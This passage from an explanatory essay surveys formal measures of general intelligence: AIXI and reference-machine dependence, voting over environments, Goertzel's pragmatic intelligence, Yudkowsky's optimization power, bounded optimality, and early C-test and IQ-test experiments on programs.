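
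We can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's prior instead. Leike and Hutter prove that some computable policy comes as close as we like to the lowest possible score, for example by storing the worst actions for the early rounds in a table. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy will follow it and score almost as badly. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI's prior.

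A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition needs no weights, but it can't rank policies, because every policy satisfies it. Hutter had proved this for AIXI, whatever the reference machine, and Leike and Hutter later showed it for every other policy.

No rival can beat the idle agent in every environment. A rival that behaves differently must at some point act when the idle agent would do nothing. One environment leads both agents to that point, then rewards inaction forever and punishes everything else forever, so the rival does worse there. We can construct such an environment for any two policies that behave differently, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from the idle agent.

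### Why prediction is safer than action

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on a reference machine, but a bad choice harms it much less than it harms AIXI. Switching to a machine that needs at most seven extra bits to run any program raises the upper bound on the predictor's total expected squared error by only 7 × (ln 2)/2, or about 2.4, over an infinite sequence. The dogmatic machine described above needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, yet AIXI may never recover from using it.

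The difference is that a predictor sees the outcome whatever it predicts, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor that gives tomorrow's rain a probability of 1% will find out tomorrow whether it rained, and enough surprises will correct its beliefs. An agent that thinks a door leads to hell won't learn whether that's true unless it opens the door. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

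Even for prediction, the invariance theorem gives only a limited guarantee. Sterkenburg explains that for any two fixed machines, the complexity per symbol on one approaches that on the other as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, we can choose machines on which their complexities differ by any amount. Two of Solomonoff's predictors with different reference machines also need not converge to the same predictions on every sequence. Any actual test uses a finite amount of data, so convergence in the limit doesn't rule out a large difference between machines.

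Making the agent explore more can help it. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this optimality standard by walking into a trap where all actions are equally bad, because no agent could do better from there. Better exploration would not fix the measure, because the agent's score would still depend on the weights.

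### A score decided by simple worlds

Even a reasonable machine biases the score towards simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Each environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰.

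The figure of 100 is only illustrative. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, which partly makes up for their smaller weights, so the cut-off could be much higher on some machines. Hibbard makes the safer claim that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. This follows because the weights of the infinitely many environments add up to at most 1.

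Hibbard adds that simplicity may be the wrong basis for the weights. We have good reason to prefer short programs when they serve as answers, as in Solomonoff's predictor, but here they serve as questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. An examiner would normally give more marks for harder questions, yet under the formula a lucky first move in a very simple game can count for more than excellent play in a difficult one. Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simplicity does not imply that a few simple environments should determine nearly all of the score.

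### Looking for a natural machine

Most people would reject the dogmatic machine as contrived. If we could say what makes a machine *natural*, we could allow only natural ones. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity, and expect that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. But they do not prove this, and we would need another standard to measure the machine's complexity.

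In 2010, Markus Müller tried to work out which machines are most natural from how often machines imitate one another. Suppose we feed random bits to a machine until it starts to imitate another, then feed random bits to that one, and so on. Machines that others can imitate with short programs should come up more often. If the long-run frequencies settled down, we could use them to judge how natural each machine is. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but report that it failed because no stable set of frequencies exists.

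We could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. This rules out a machine with a built-in bias that takes a long program to describe. However, we still have to choose the standard machine, and a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement if its policy is simple. To simulate the machine that makes AIXI always press left, the standard machine needs a program containing little more than a description of the standard machine itself, the policy and the odds.

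Averaging over all universal machines still requires a choice, because we must decide how much weight to give each machine, and we are just as free in choosing the weights as in choosing a single machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor that takes such an average and updates the weights as it receives more data. He proves that any such average is equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor on some single machine.

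Young's method shows how data can correct a poor choice of weights. If the machine that generated a set of documents starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the predictor's total loss is at most ten bits more than that machine's. With 1,000 documents, that averages at most a hundredth of a bit per document. But the result covers only prediction, so it doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior.

*Artificiality's First Exam* takes the opposite approach and deliberately chooses a reference machine full of human knowledge, a language model. It measures a program written in ordinary words by how improbable those words are under the model. On such a machine, the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro has the short description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A bare Turing machine would need the country names spelled out.

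This makes the choice much less arbitrary for anyone interested in problems that people find meaningful. But it takes humans as the standard, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid, and which description is shorter can still depend on the language model used. The proposal also concerns sequences and other puzzles with a checkable answer, not agents whose actions affect what they see.

### Letting environments vote

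Alexander drops numerical weights and compares agents in pairs. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earned more reward in it, and a rule combines the votes. He defends ignoring the size of the difference in reward by pointing out that for any environment, there is another that differs only in that it gives 10,000 times as much reward.

Simple majority voting among environments doesn't work because it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three agents finish in the order X, Y, Z in the first environment, Y, Z, X in the second, and Z, X, Y in the third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, so no agent comes first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, no rule can turn voters' rankings into a consistent group ranking and meet two modest conditions without making one voter a dictator. The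 conditions are that the rule respects unanimous preferences and that its ranking of any two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.

With infinitely many voters, other rules become possible. Alexander uses a *free ultrafilter*, in effect a list of which sets of environments count as winning blocs. Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins, the overlap of two winning blocs wins, and exactly one of any set and its complement wins. The condition on overlaps prevents cycles like the one above. "Free" means that no single environment is a winning bloc.

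So no finite group of environments can win either. If the list of voters contains each environment once, the environments of up to 100 bits can't decide any comparison. This removes all bias towards simplicity, which may go too far, because an agent could do better than its rival in every environment of up to a billion bits and still lose.

The arbitrariness also remains. Suppose an agent plays brilliantly if its first observation is an even number and otherwise does nothing. Depending on the ultrafilter, either the "even" environments or the "odd" ones are a winning bloc, so the rule must rank this agent exactly equal either to one that always plays brilliantly or to one that never does anything. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one, so we could never carry out the vote.

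Alexander accepts this. He thinks different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence, and he prefers to keep the arbitrary choice of electorate as an explicit parameter. His method lets him prove general facts about comparisons of intelligence, for example that replacing both members of one kind of two-agent team with more intelligent ones makes the team more intelligent. But it can't be used to determine which of two actual agents is more intelligent.

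### Is the mistake to separate software from the world?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) thinks these problems come from treating an agent as software, which he compares with Descartes' view that an immaterial mind controls a body. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about the intelligence of the program alone depends on a choice of interpreter. He sees Leike and Hutter's results as an example of this.

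Bennett therefore describes an agent as part of its environment. He starts with the possible states of the world and the statements that are true in them. A body can register and express only some of these statements, which he calls its *vocabulary*. A task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs, and a policy is a statement that restricts the possible outputs. If several policies fit the examples so far, Bennett prefers the *weakest* policy, the one that rules out the least, over the shortest.

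For example, a cook has so far had to choose between rice and peanut stew, and the guests have always wanted rice. "Serve rice" and "serve anything without peanuts" both fit those choices. The first is shorter, but the second permits more meals, so Bennett's learner would choose it and could then serve pasta when that became an option. Writing a policy in a different language can change its length without changing its weakness, which depends on what the policy permits. Bennett reports that in experiments, weak policies generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as simple ones.

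His point about interpreters is good, and later work supports the wider concern about treating agents as if they stood outside their world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI, when it is part of the environment, fails in several ways that critics had described informally. But placing the agent inside the world does not by itself determine the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that learn alongside one another, still fixes a reference machine at the start.

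Bennett avoids a reference machine, but his measure depends on the vocabulary, which affects a policy's weakness, or the number of outputs it permits. Reaching his upper limit on intelligence would require searching infinitely many vocabularies. His proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would imply that the world favors some goals over others. But equal weighting isn't a neutral starting point until we say what we are counting, since Hibbard gave equal weight to all environments of a given size and found that every agent tied, while Bennett gives equal weight to all tasks and finds that one strategy is best.

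### Choosing the weights openly

Hibbard proposes a more modest repair, in which environments are written in an ordinary programming language and only programs between a minimum and a maximum length are included. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating the score, and the maximum makes the number of environments finite, so complex ones can count as much as simple ones, or more. He would also use numbers for actions and observations, and build arithmetic into the language, because small changes in physical situations often have small effects. An agent could then learn from situations similar but not identical to the present one.

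This excludes Hibbard's chess machine and makes the results easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the language and both limits. Hibbard does not present these choices as neutral. He thinks our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world, so a useful measure needs weights that reflect that world.

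## Can the definition be tied to the real world and to limited resources?

Ben Goertzel has put weights that reflect the real world into a formula. He informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) says this basically agrees with Legg and Hutter's definition but puts more emphasis on the real world. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel wanted to avoid both too much mathematical generality and too much dependence on human beings. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) gave two formal measures.

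The simpler one is *pragmatic general intelligence*:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment, and V is the reward we expect the agent π to earn there for that goal. Legg and Hutter's environments each come with a goal built in, but Goertzel separates the two and tells the agent its goal. A goal can therefore count for more in one environment than in another, as catching fish counts for more beside a lake than in a desert. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) explains that each goal also has a natural time-scale, so we can use the measure to judge a chess move over an afternoon and a forestry plan over decades.

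Suppose an agent may be in an office or a forest, and the office has 90% of the weight. A clerk does well at filing but is helpless outdoors, while a ranger is fairly good at most things.

| | Weight | Clerk's reward | Ranger's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing in the office | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Repairs in the office | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Finding food in the forest | 0.08 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Building a shelter in the forest | 0.02 | 0 | 0.9 |
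| Π | | 0.621 | 0.441 |

The clerk wins in this world. If the office and the forest had equal weight, the ranger would win by 0.645 to 0.345.

Goertzel therefore measures *intellectual breadth* separately, by how evenly an agent's success is spread over the situations that count. He uses entropy, which is 0 bits if all the success comes from one situation and 2 bits if it comes equally from four. If both agents use the same resources, the clerk has a breadth of 0.43 bits and the ranger 1.67. Breadth doesn't measure how well an agent does, because an agent that earned 0.01 on every task would be as broad as one that earned 0.9 on every task.

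### Who sets the weights?

We could take the weights from the agent's own surroundings. Goertzel describes a method for estimating his measures by observing a real system in its real environment. But a tapeworm is very well suited to the one environment it meets and the few goals it could have, so weights taken from its own life would give it a very high score. To compare a tapeworm with a person, we need to use the same weights for both, and someone has to choose whose surroundings those weights come from.

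We also can't determine from observation how much each situation matters. An office may have a fire once in thirty years. If we weight situations by how often they occur, an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring the fire alarm. Most people would give fires more weight than that, but we can't work out how much more from the records.

In a footnote to his working definition for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser accepts this and suggests weighting preferences and environments by how much we care about them. We care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can achieve in our solar system than inside a black hole. This is a sensible way to decide what to measure, but it means that an agent's score can change when the world does, even if the agent stays the same. If half the office workers moved to the forest, the clerk's measured intelligence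 would fall.

It's doubtful whether a score for one world measures *general* intelligence. A defender can reply that people would probably do badly in many of Legg and Hutter's environments too. Goertzel wanted a measure that combined some universality with some specialisation, because he thinks people and practical AI systems combine the two. His measure would be a fair compromise only if the chosen world were varied enough for the clerk to score badly in it.

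### Dividing by the resources used

Goertzel's other measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides the reward for each task by Q, a single number that combines the time, memory, energy and all other resources the agent uses on it. The idea is appealing when two agents achieve the same thing. *Living Together* (2017) holds that if two agents have the same goal and the same information, we could judge the one that uses fewer resources to be more intelligent.

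Dividing by resources causes problems when agents achieve different results. If a guesser earns 0.1 using 1 unit of resources and a careful worker earns 0.9 using 10 units, the guesser scores 0.1 and the worker 0.09. An agent that did almost nothing could outscore both if it used few enough resources.

The formula also favours erratic agents, because it averages 1/Q rather than Q. Suppose two agents earn the same reward, but one always uses 2 units while the other uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units the other half. The steady agent's reward is multiplied by 0.5 and the erratic agent's by 0.505, even though the erratic agent uses about 25 times as much on average.

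Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids both problems by treating success and each resource as separate objectives. One agent then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither the guesser nor the worker ranks higher, which seems right, but we no longer have a single number.

### Counting better outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts from outcomes instead of rewards. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he asks how small a target an agent has hit. We list the possible outcomes, count those that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and take a logarithm:

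optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

A machine with 20 on/off switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. Finding the single best setting takes 20 bits of optimization power, while finding one of the best 1,024 takes 10 bits.

The measure uses only the order of the agent's own preferences, so we can compare agents that want different things. A saboteur who wanted the worst setting and found it would also score 20 bits.

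Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with these bits. He includes "cross-domain" because a spider can hit a tiny target in the space of possible webs but do very little else, and "efficient" because, as one commenter on *Optimization* (2008) pointed out, exhaustive search usually comes out best if we ignore time and resources. Muehlhauser's working definition, optimization power divided by resources used, is a version of Yudkowsky's.

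Hitting a small target isn't always difficult, though. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all 0s and all 1s qualify, and success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must play as a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, even though a few lines of code can do the first task but not the second.

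Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who could only try random outputs and be told "yes" or "no". That is true, but it means the measure reflects how hard a problem is for someone guessing at random, and we usually want to know how hard it is for agents that can see patterns.

More bits also do not always mean a much better result. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better, and concludes that such an AI is nothing to fear.

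The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the machine with 20 switches can do only four different things, and we count those instead of the settings, finding the best one counts as 2 bits instead of 20. Most real problems have no obvious list of possibilities to count.

### Whose preferences?

To count the better outcomes, we have to know what the agent wants. Robin Hanson objected that without some limit on the preferences we consider, we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of something. For example, a stone in a field would count as extremely powerful if we assumed that it wanted to lie exactly there.

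Yudkowsky answers by measuring the length of the explanation. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence, and we explain it by saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Describing the sequence takes about 30 bits, the same as recording the flips, so the explanation saves no bits. If the same sequence came up ten times in a row, we could describe it once and save about 270 bits.

Even then, "this sequence always comes up" would describe the result as well as "something wants this sequence". Saying that a process wants something becomes useful when we can predict where it will end but not how it will get there. For example, a player facing Deep Blue could be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves.

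This is a good way to rule out the ambitious stone, but it works less well for people. Someone who loses a game to a child may have played badly or wanted the child to win. The same moves would score very differently under each explanation, and we might need to watch many more games to tell which is right.

### A rich fool and a poor genius

Hanson also asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which likewise let people get things that would otherwise be unlikely. Suppose a rich fool and a poor genius each want a house design for an awkward plot, and both end up with the best of 1,048,576 possible designs. The fool hires an architect, and the genius works it out with library books.

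| | Rich fool | Poor genius |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Own time | 2 hours | 400 hours |
| Money | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Bits per hour | 10 | 0.05 |
| Bits per $1,000 | 0.2 | 20 |

The fool and the genius have equal scores before we divide by time or money. If we divide by time, the fool is 200 times as intelligent as the genius, but if we divide by money, the genius is 100 times as intelligent as the fool.

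Adding 100 hours for the architect, who arguably did the thinking, lowers the fool's figure to about 0.2 bits per hour, which is still four times the genius's. This is now a score for the architect, who also had teachers, books and software. One commenter said that he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this is why he speaks of optimization *processes*. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. But a score for the whole process doesn't measure how intelligent any one participant is.

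IQ tests deal with tools by giving everyone the same ones. Another approach is to change the baseline and compare each person's result with what they would have got by acting at random with their own means. If one in four architects in the phone book would have produced the best design, the fool gets only 2 bits for obtaining it, while the genius, who could not afford an architect, still gets 20.

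This gives the ranking most people would want, but it would be unfair to someone who had spent twenty years cleverly building a fortune and then hired the architect. Her baseline would include the fortune, so she would get 2 bits, the same as the fool. To give her credit for building the fortune, we would have to start measuring twenty years earlier.

### The person who wants nothing to change

Suppose a woman already lives in her ideal house and is happy to stay there. If the baseline is the full list of designs, she scores 20 bits for staying. If the baseline is what would happen if she did nothing, she scores 0, because doing nothing already gives her the best outcome. We couldn't tell from either score whether she was the cleverest person in the country.

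A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) raised a similar case, in which someone is maximally happy watching television all day but we would hesitate to call them powerful. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. We could account for this by assigning tacos a lower default probability in the desert. But then we would need to know the default probability of everything, and the commenter thought that working this out was essentially the whole problem.

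Other readers worried that the default depends on the observer. Someone who understands an agent perfectly is never surprised by what it does, so perhaps for that person it optimizes nothing. A defender replied that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be *if no optimizer were present*, which even a perfectly informed observer can consider. This answers the objection, as long as we can say what the world would be like without the agent.

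We could learn more about the contented woman by seeing what she would do if the roof leaked. That means scoring her over hypothetical situations and weighting each one, as Goertzel's formula does.

### Attempts at repair

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which describes what we expect if the agent doesn't act. It then tries to account for *how much* better one outcome is than another. One version calculates the share of the default expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with value measured from the worst outcome.

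This measure is flawed because the score depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome is impossible. Suppose four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the agent gets 5. That outcome supplies 5/8 of the total value, so the agent scores about 0.7 bits. Adding a disaster worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score to about 2 bits.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up, sets out six formal conditions. The score should vary smoothly, and it should not depend on the zero point or the unit of the value scale. It should be zero when expected value does not change, and higher when expected value is higher. It should also be an average of scores for individual outcomes. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected value on a rescaled axis, so such a measure adds little to what we already knew.

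Yudkowsky's measure fails some of these conditions. If an agent has a 1 in 4 chance of winning a prize without acting, it scores 2 bits for a win and 0 for a loss, so an agent that does nothing averages half a bit.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have done at least as much good. The follow-up measures disturbance by *relative entropy*, which is zero when nothing changes. In the prize example, doing nothing now scores 0, raising the chance of winning to 1/2 scores about 0.2 bits, and making the win certain scores 2 bits. An agent that also rearranges the furniture gets no extra credit, because winning didn't require it.

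This is a clear improvement, but the contented woman still scores 0. People also disagree about what the score should reward. One reader compared getting away with an armed robbery, which is hard, with taking a menial job that pays more. The conditions require the job to score higher, but the reader saw no reason to count the robbery as less optimization. The reply was that we may want to credit only *useful* optimization. Optimization and useful optimization are different quantities, and people use "power" for both.

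### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, the computer scientist Stuart Russell dealt with limited resources in another way, by making the limits part of the problem. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes his idea, *bounded optimality*. We fix a machine, a set of environments with a probability for each, and a measure of success. On every turn, the machine runs the agent's program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program continues on the next turn. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average success on that machine.

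AIXI would score very poorly under this definition, since it would compute forever and never act. The definition also corrects a weakness in Legg and Hutter's formula, whose environments stay paused while an agent thinks, however long that takes.

Which program is best depends on the machine. Suppose a quick rule needs 5,000 steps to choose a move and a planner needs 500,000.

| | Small machine, 10,000 steps per turn | Large machine, 1,000,000 steps per turn |
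|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planner | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the small machine, the planner chooses a move only once in 50 turns, and the default action does the rest.

Bounded optimality gives a programmer the right target, but it makes machines harder to compare. If we compare raw scores, the planner on the large machine beats the quick rule on the small one, partly because of its hardware. If we divide each score by the best possible score on the same machine, we measure how good the program is for its hardware. The quick rule then gets 100% if it is the best program for the small machine, and the planner gets 90% if the best possible score on the large machine is 1. The program in a thermostat might also get 100%.

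We would also have to know the best possible score. Orseau and Ring combine Russell's idea with universal intelligence by limiting an agent's steps per turn and its memory, but still testing it in all computable environments. Only finitely many programs fit in a fixed memory, so one of them must be the best, and an ordinary computer could run it. But the definition is uncomputable, so there is no general method for finding it.

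### When the world runs the agent

In Russell's set-up, the agent still has a private computer that nothing in the environment can affect. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in two stages. First, they put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. On every turn the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program the agent gets. People could then upgrade the agent, or an accident could damage it, and the agent could in principle predict both.

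This allows environments that respond to an agent's code as well as its actions, such as the customers who can read a shopkeeper's code. But it also means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the full reward.

Next, they let the environment do the agent's computing. The agent gets as much computation as its world provides, so the definition no longer needs a time limit. The only remaining limit is the length of the initial program. An agent's score is the value we expect to result from placing that program's bits in the world.

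Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. With a limit of 100 bits, the agent might be a 10 × 10 square of cells, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible agents. Some of the cells form a pattern called its heart, and the agent scores a point for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to dodge them or defend itself.

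This is the most realistic of the definitions because it models thinking as using physical resources and lets an agent improve the hardware it runs on. For example, a program that earns money and buys faster computers gets credit for the results.

This definition is also the hardest to use for comparisons. After the first step, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear, and Orseau and Ring say that the framework leaves open what an agent is and what it means for one to die. We can still compare two initial programs by putting them in the same place in the same world and using the same measure of success, but the score is then for the bits placed there at the start. If the rich fool's fortune is not among those bits, it counts as part of the world, and his score is as high as before.

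### Time, energy, data or money?

Yudkowsky admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing bits by "total resources" was handwaving. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. Blind search shows why the ratio misleads, because it needs about a million times as many tries to get 40 bits as to get 20.

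Hanson suggested describing a system by a *production function*, which gives the system's output for every combination of inputs. Two systems' production functions can cross. For example, if one system reaches 30 bits in an hour and 32 in ten hours, while another reaches 20 in an hour and 40 in ten, which system is better depends on the deadline. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system outranks another only if it does better with the same resources.

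Sometimes we can rank two programs without choosing which resource to count. When compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, cmix-neif produced a smaller file than tufazip in less time and on more modest hardware, so it ranks higher whether we count time, energy or running cost.

The comparison between AI and people is less clear, for example in GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Apart from the action counts and the person's eight minutes, the figures here are rough estimates, and the wage is an assumption.

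| Resource | Person | Model | Who uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the game | the median | below the median on 96% of levels | the model |
| Words read or heard beforehand | a few hundred million | probably over ten trillion | the person |
| Energy during the game | 10,000 joules for the brain | 10,000 joules per second for a server with eight graphics processors | probably the person |
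| Time | 8 minutes | depends on the set-up | the model, if it takes under 8 minutes |
| Money | $4 at $30 an hour | depends on the price | the model, if it costs under $4 |

Each row also hides a choice. A server usually handles many users at once, so each game should bear only part of its energy. And if data includes what a person has *seen*, the second row may change. At ten million bits per second, one eye takes in about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of twenty, while ten trillion words of text come to about 5 × 10¹⁴. (Models also train on images, which makes the comparison less certain.)

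Converting everything into money would give a single denominator, but prices change for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so a model would count as more intelligent whenever electricity got cheaper. Yudkowsky also objected that relying on market prices only passes the problem of valuation to investors, who may be wrong, and that we can't use those prices to judge the intelligence of the economy that sets them.

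The period over which we count energy use matters too. *Living Together* gives the example of someone who has kicked a ball over a fence. Climbing over might take the least energy at first, but if the neighbour gets angry, the dispute could use more energy than the climb saved.

We have to decide whether to count the energy used to train a model. Feeding a person for twenty years takes about 17.5 megawatt-hours. If training a model took 100 gigawatt-hours, that would be enough energy to feed about 5,700 people from birth to age twenty. The model would look extremely wasteful if it did the work of one person, but if it did the work of a million, its training would have used far less energy per worker than feeding a person to that age.

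## What happened when these definitions were turned into tests?

A tester has to settle all these choices about tasks, weights, time and resources before scoring any subject. A few researchers have done so, starting from definitions that rely on Kolmogorov complexity. They tested people, a program from a student project and several learning algorithms, and some of the results surprised them.

### Letter sequences of known difficulty

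In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published the *C-test*, short for comprehension test. Like many IQ tests, it asks for the next letter in a sequence, but its difficulty ratings come from a calculation and not from how many people fail. The rating of a sequence is its Kt, Levin's measure that combines a program's length with its running time. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives these examples:

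| Complexity | Sequence | Next letter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | three letters forward each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | two alternating sequences, one going back by one letter and the other forward by two |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | from the seventh letter on, each letter is one step past the letter four places before it |

(The last pattern would be more regular with a second b in fourth place, giving the groups c a b b, d b c c and e c d d, so the printed version may have lost a letter.)

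Any sequence has many possible continuations, as the puzzle about 2, 4, 6, 8 showed. The C-test therefore uses only sequences whose simplest pattern has no alternative of similar complexity, which also makes the choice of reference machine matter less. The items range in complexity from 7 to 14 because the designers found simpler ones trivial and harder ones very difficult.

People got fewer items right as complexity rose, and those who did well also tended to do well on an ordinary IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the experimental procedure amateur and point out that results on many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ too. The link between complexity and difficulty is more impressive, because a formula that doesn't mention people predicted what people would find hard.

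The C-test weights all difficulty levels equally or gives harder ones more weight. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an item of complexity 7 would count 128 times as much as one of complexity 14. Hernández-Orallo therefore denies that universal intelligence is the natural extension of the C-test to tasks that involve acting. The program that generates a letter sequence is also the solution to the puzzle, so its complexity measures how hard the puzzle is. But an environment can be far more complex than the simplest policy that does well in it.

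He would grade environments by the length of that policy. If an agent's own program is 80 bits long, it can't do acceptably well in any environment with a difficulty above 80, because every acceptable policy there is longer than 80 bits. Its total score is therefore finite even if every level of difficulty counts equally. This removes the bias towards easy tasks, but a tester still has to decide what counts as acceptable and which of the infinitely many environments at each level to use. One of his options for choosing the environments is to bring back the weights based on *K*.

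### A small program with a normal IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines from a third-year undergraduate project. The program used keywords to identify the type of question and then applied a fixed method. For number sequences, it tried common rules, such as adding a constant to each term or multiplying each term by a constant. For questions such as "What completes the first word and starts the second: wi..nt", it searched a list of 25,143 words to find letters that fit both, such as "re", which gives "wire" and "rent".

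Over 12 IQ tests the program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100. It scored 112.5 on one test but only 59 and 60 on two others, a much wider spread than we would expect from a person. The average somewhat overstates its ability. The program could do only the few kinds of puzzle it was written for, and most types of question, including pictures and odd-one-out problems, were beyond it. Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks that random guessing would earn on those. They also retyped most of the questions in a form it could read.

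The same program can score slightly better than people on C-tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare the effect on their research plan to "a fatal torpedo". The result didn't affect the mathematics of the C-test, but it seriously undermined its use as a test of machines.

A program's skill at these puzzles, like Deep Blue's skill at chess, implies nothing about its other abilities. A programmer could write a program that solves the hard puzzles but fails the easy ones. Psychologists establish which abilities correlate by testing a population, but there is no natural population of machines to test.

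In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI developers to give their machines IQ tests, though he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that someone had already given a machine such tests. Testers could keep only the questions that machines still fail, but the test would then measure how human a system is, much as websites do when they ask visitors to read distorted letters. Testers would also have to replace the questions every time the machines improved.

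### A test that can stop at any moment

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for subjects as different as an ape and a very fast program. They wanted a rough score after a short time and a better one if the test continued. They started from Legg and Hutter's formula. But sampling environments by its weights could return the same environment half of the time, and environments of complexity 4 or less would make up about 95% of the sample. Many environments would also be useless because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

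They therefore require that an agent can always affect its rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes the "hell" that Leike and Hutter used to control AIXI. It also excludes ordinary draughts, where some positions are lost whatever the player does, unless a late defeat scores better than an early one. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.

The test then adapts to the subject:

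1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment of about the current complexity, and let the agent act until time runs out.
3. Raise or lower the complexity in proportion to the agent's average reward.
4. Increase the time limit by half and return to step 2.

The score is the average reward over the environments so far. An average reward of 0.4 raises the complexity from 10 to 12, and one of −0.4 lowers it from 10 to 8. An agent's total reward therefore largely determines the complexity it reaches, so the score can reflect difficulty without including it directly.

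An agent could cheat by acting at random until it was ahead and then doing nothing. To prevent this, the test ignores the latest actions in proportion to the idle time that follows them. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of its time and then stops, only the first five count.

The test penalizes slow subjects. Suppose a person needs one second to act. The first 35 environments take about three seconds in total, and each ends before the person can do anything. After 21 minutes the test has used 50 environments, so a person who earned the maximum reward in each of the last 15 would still average only 0.3, while an equally good program that acts within a microsecond would average 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters more when the test is short, and they let testers choose a later starting point for a subject they know something about. But the test was meant to treat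 all subjects alike, and they object that separately configured tests don't give comparable results.

### Twenty people against a simple algorithm

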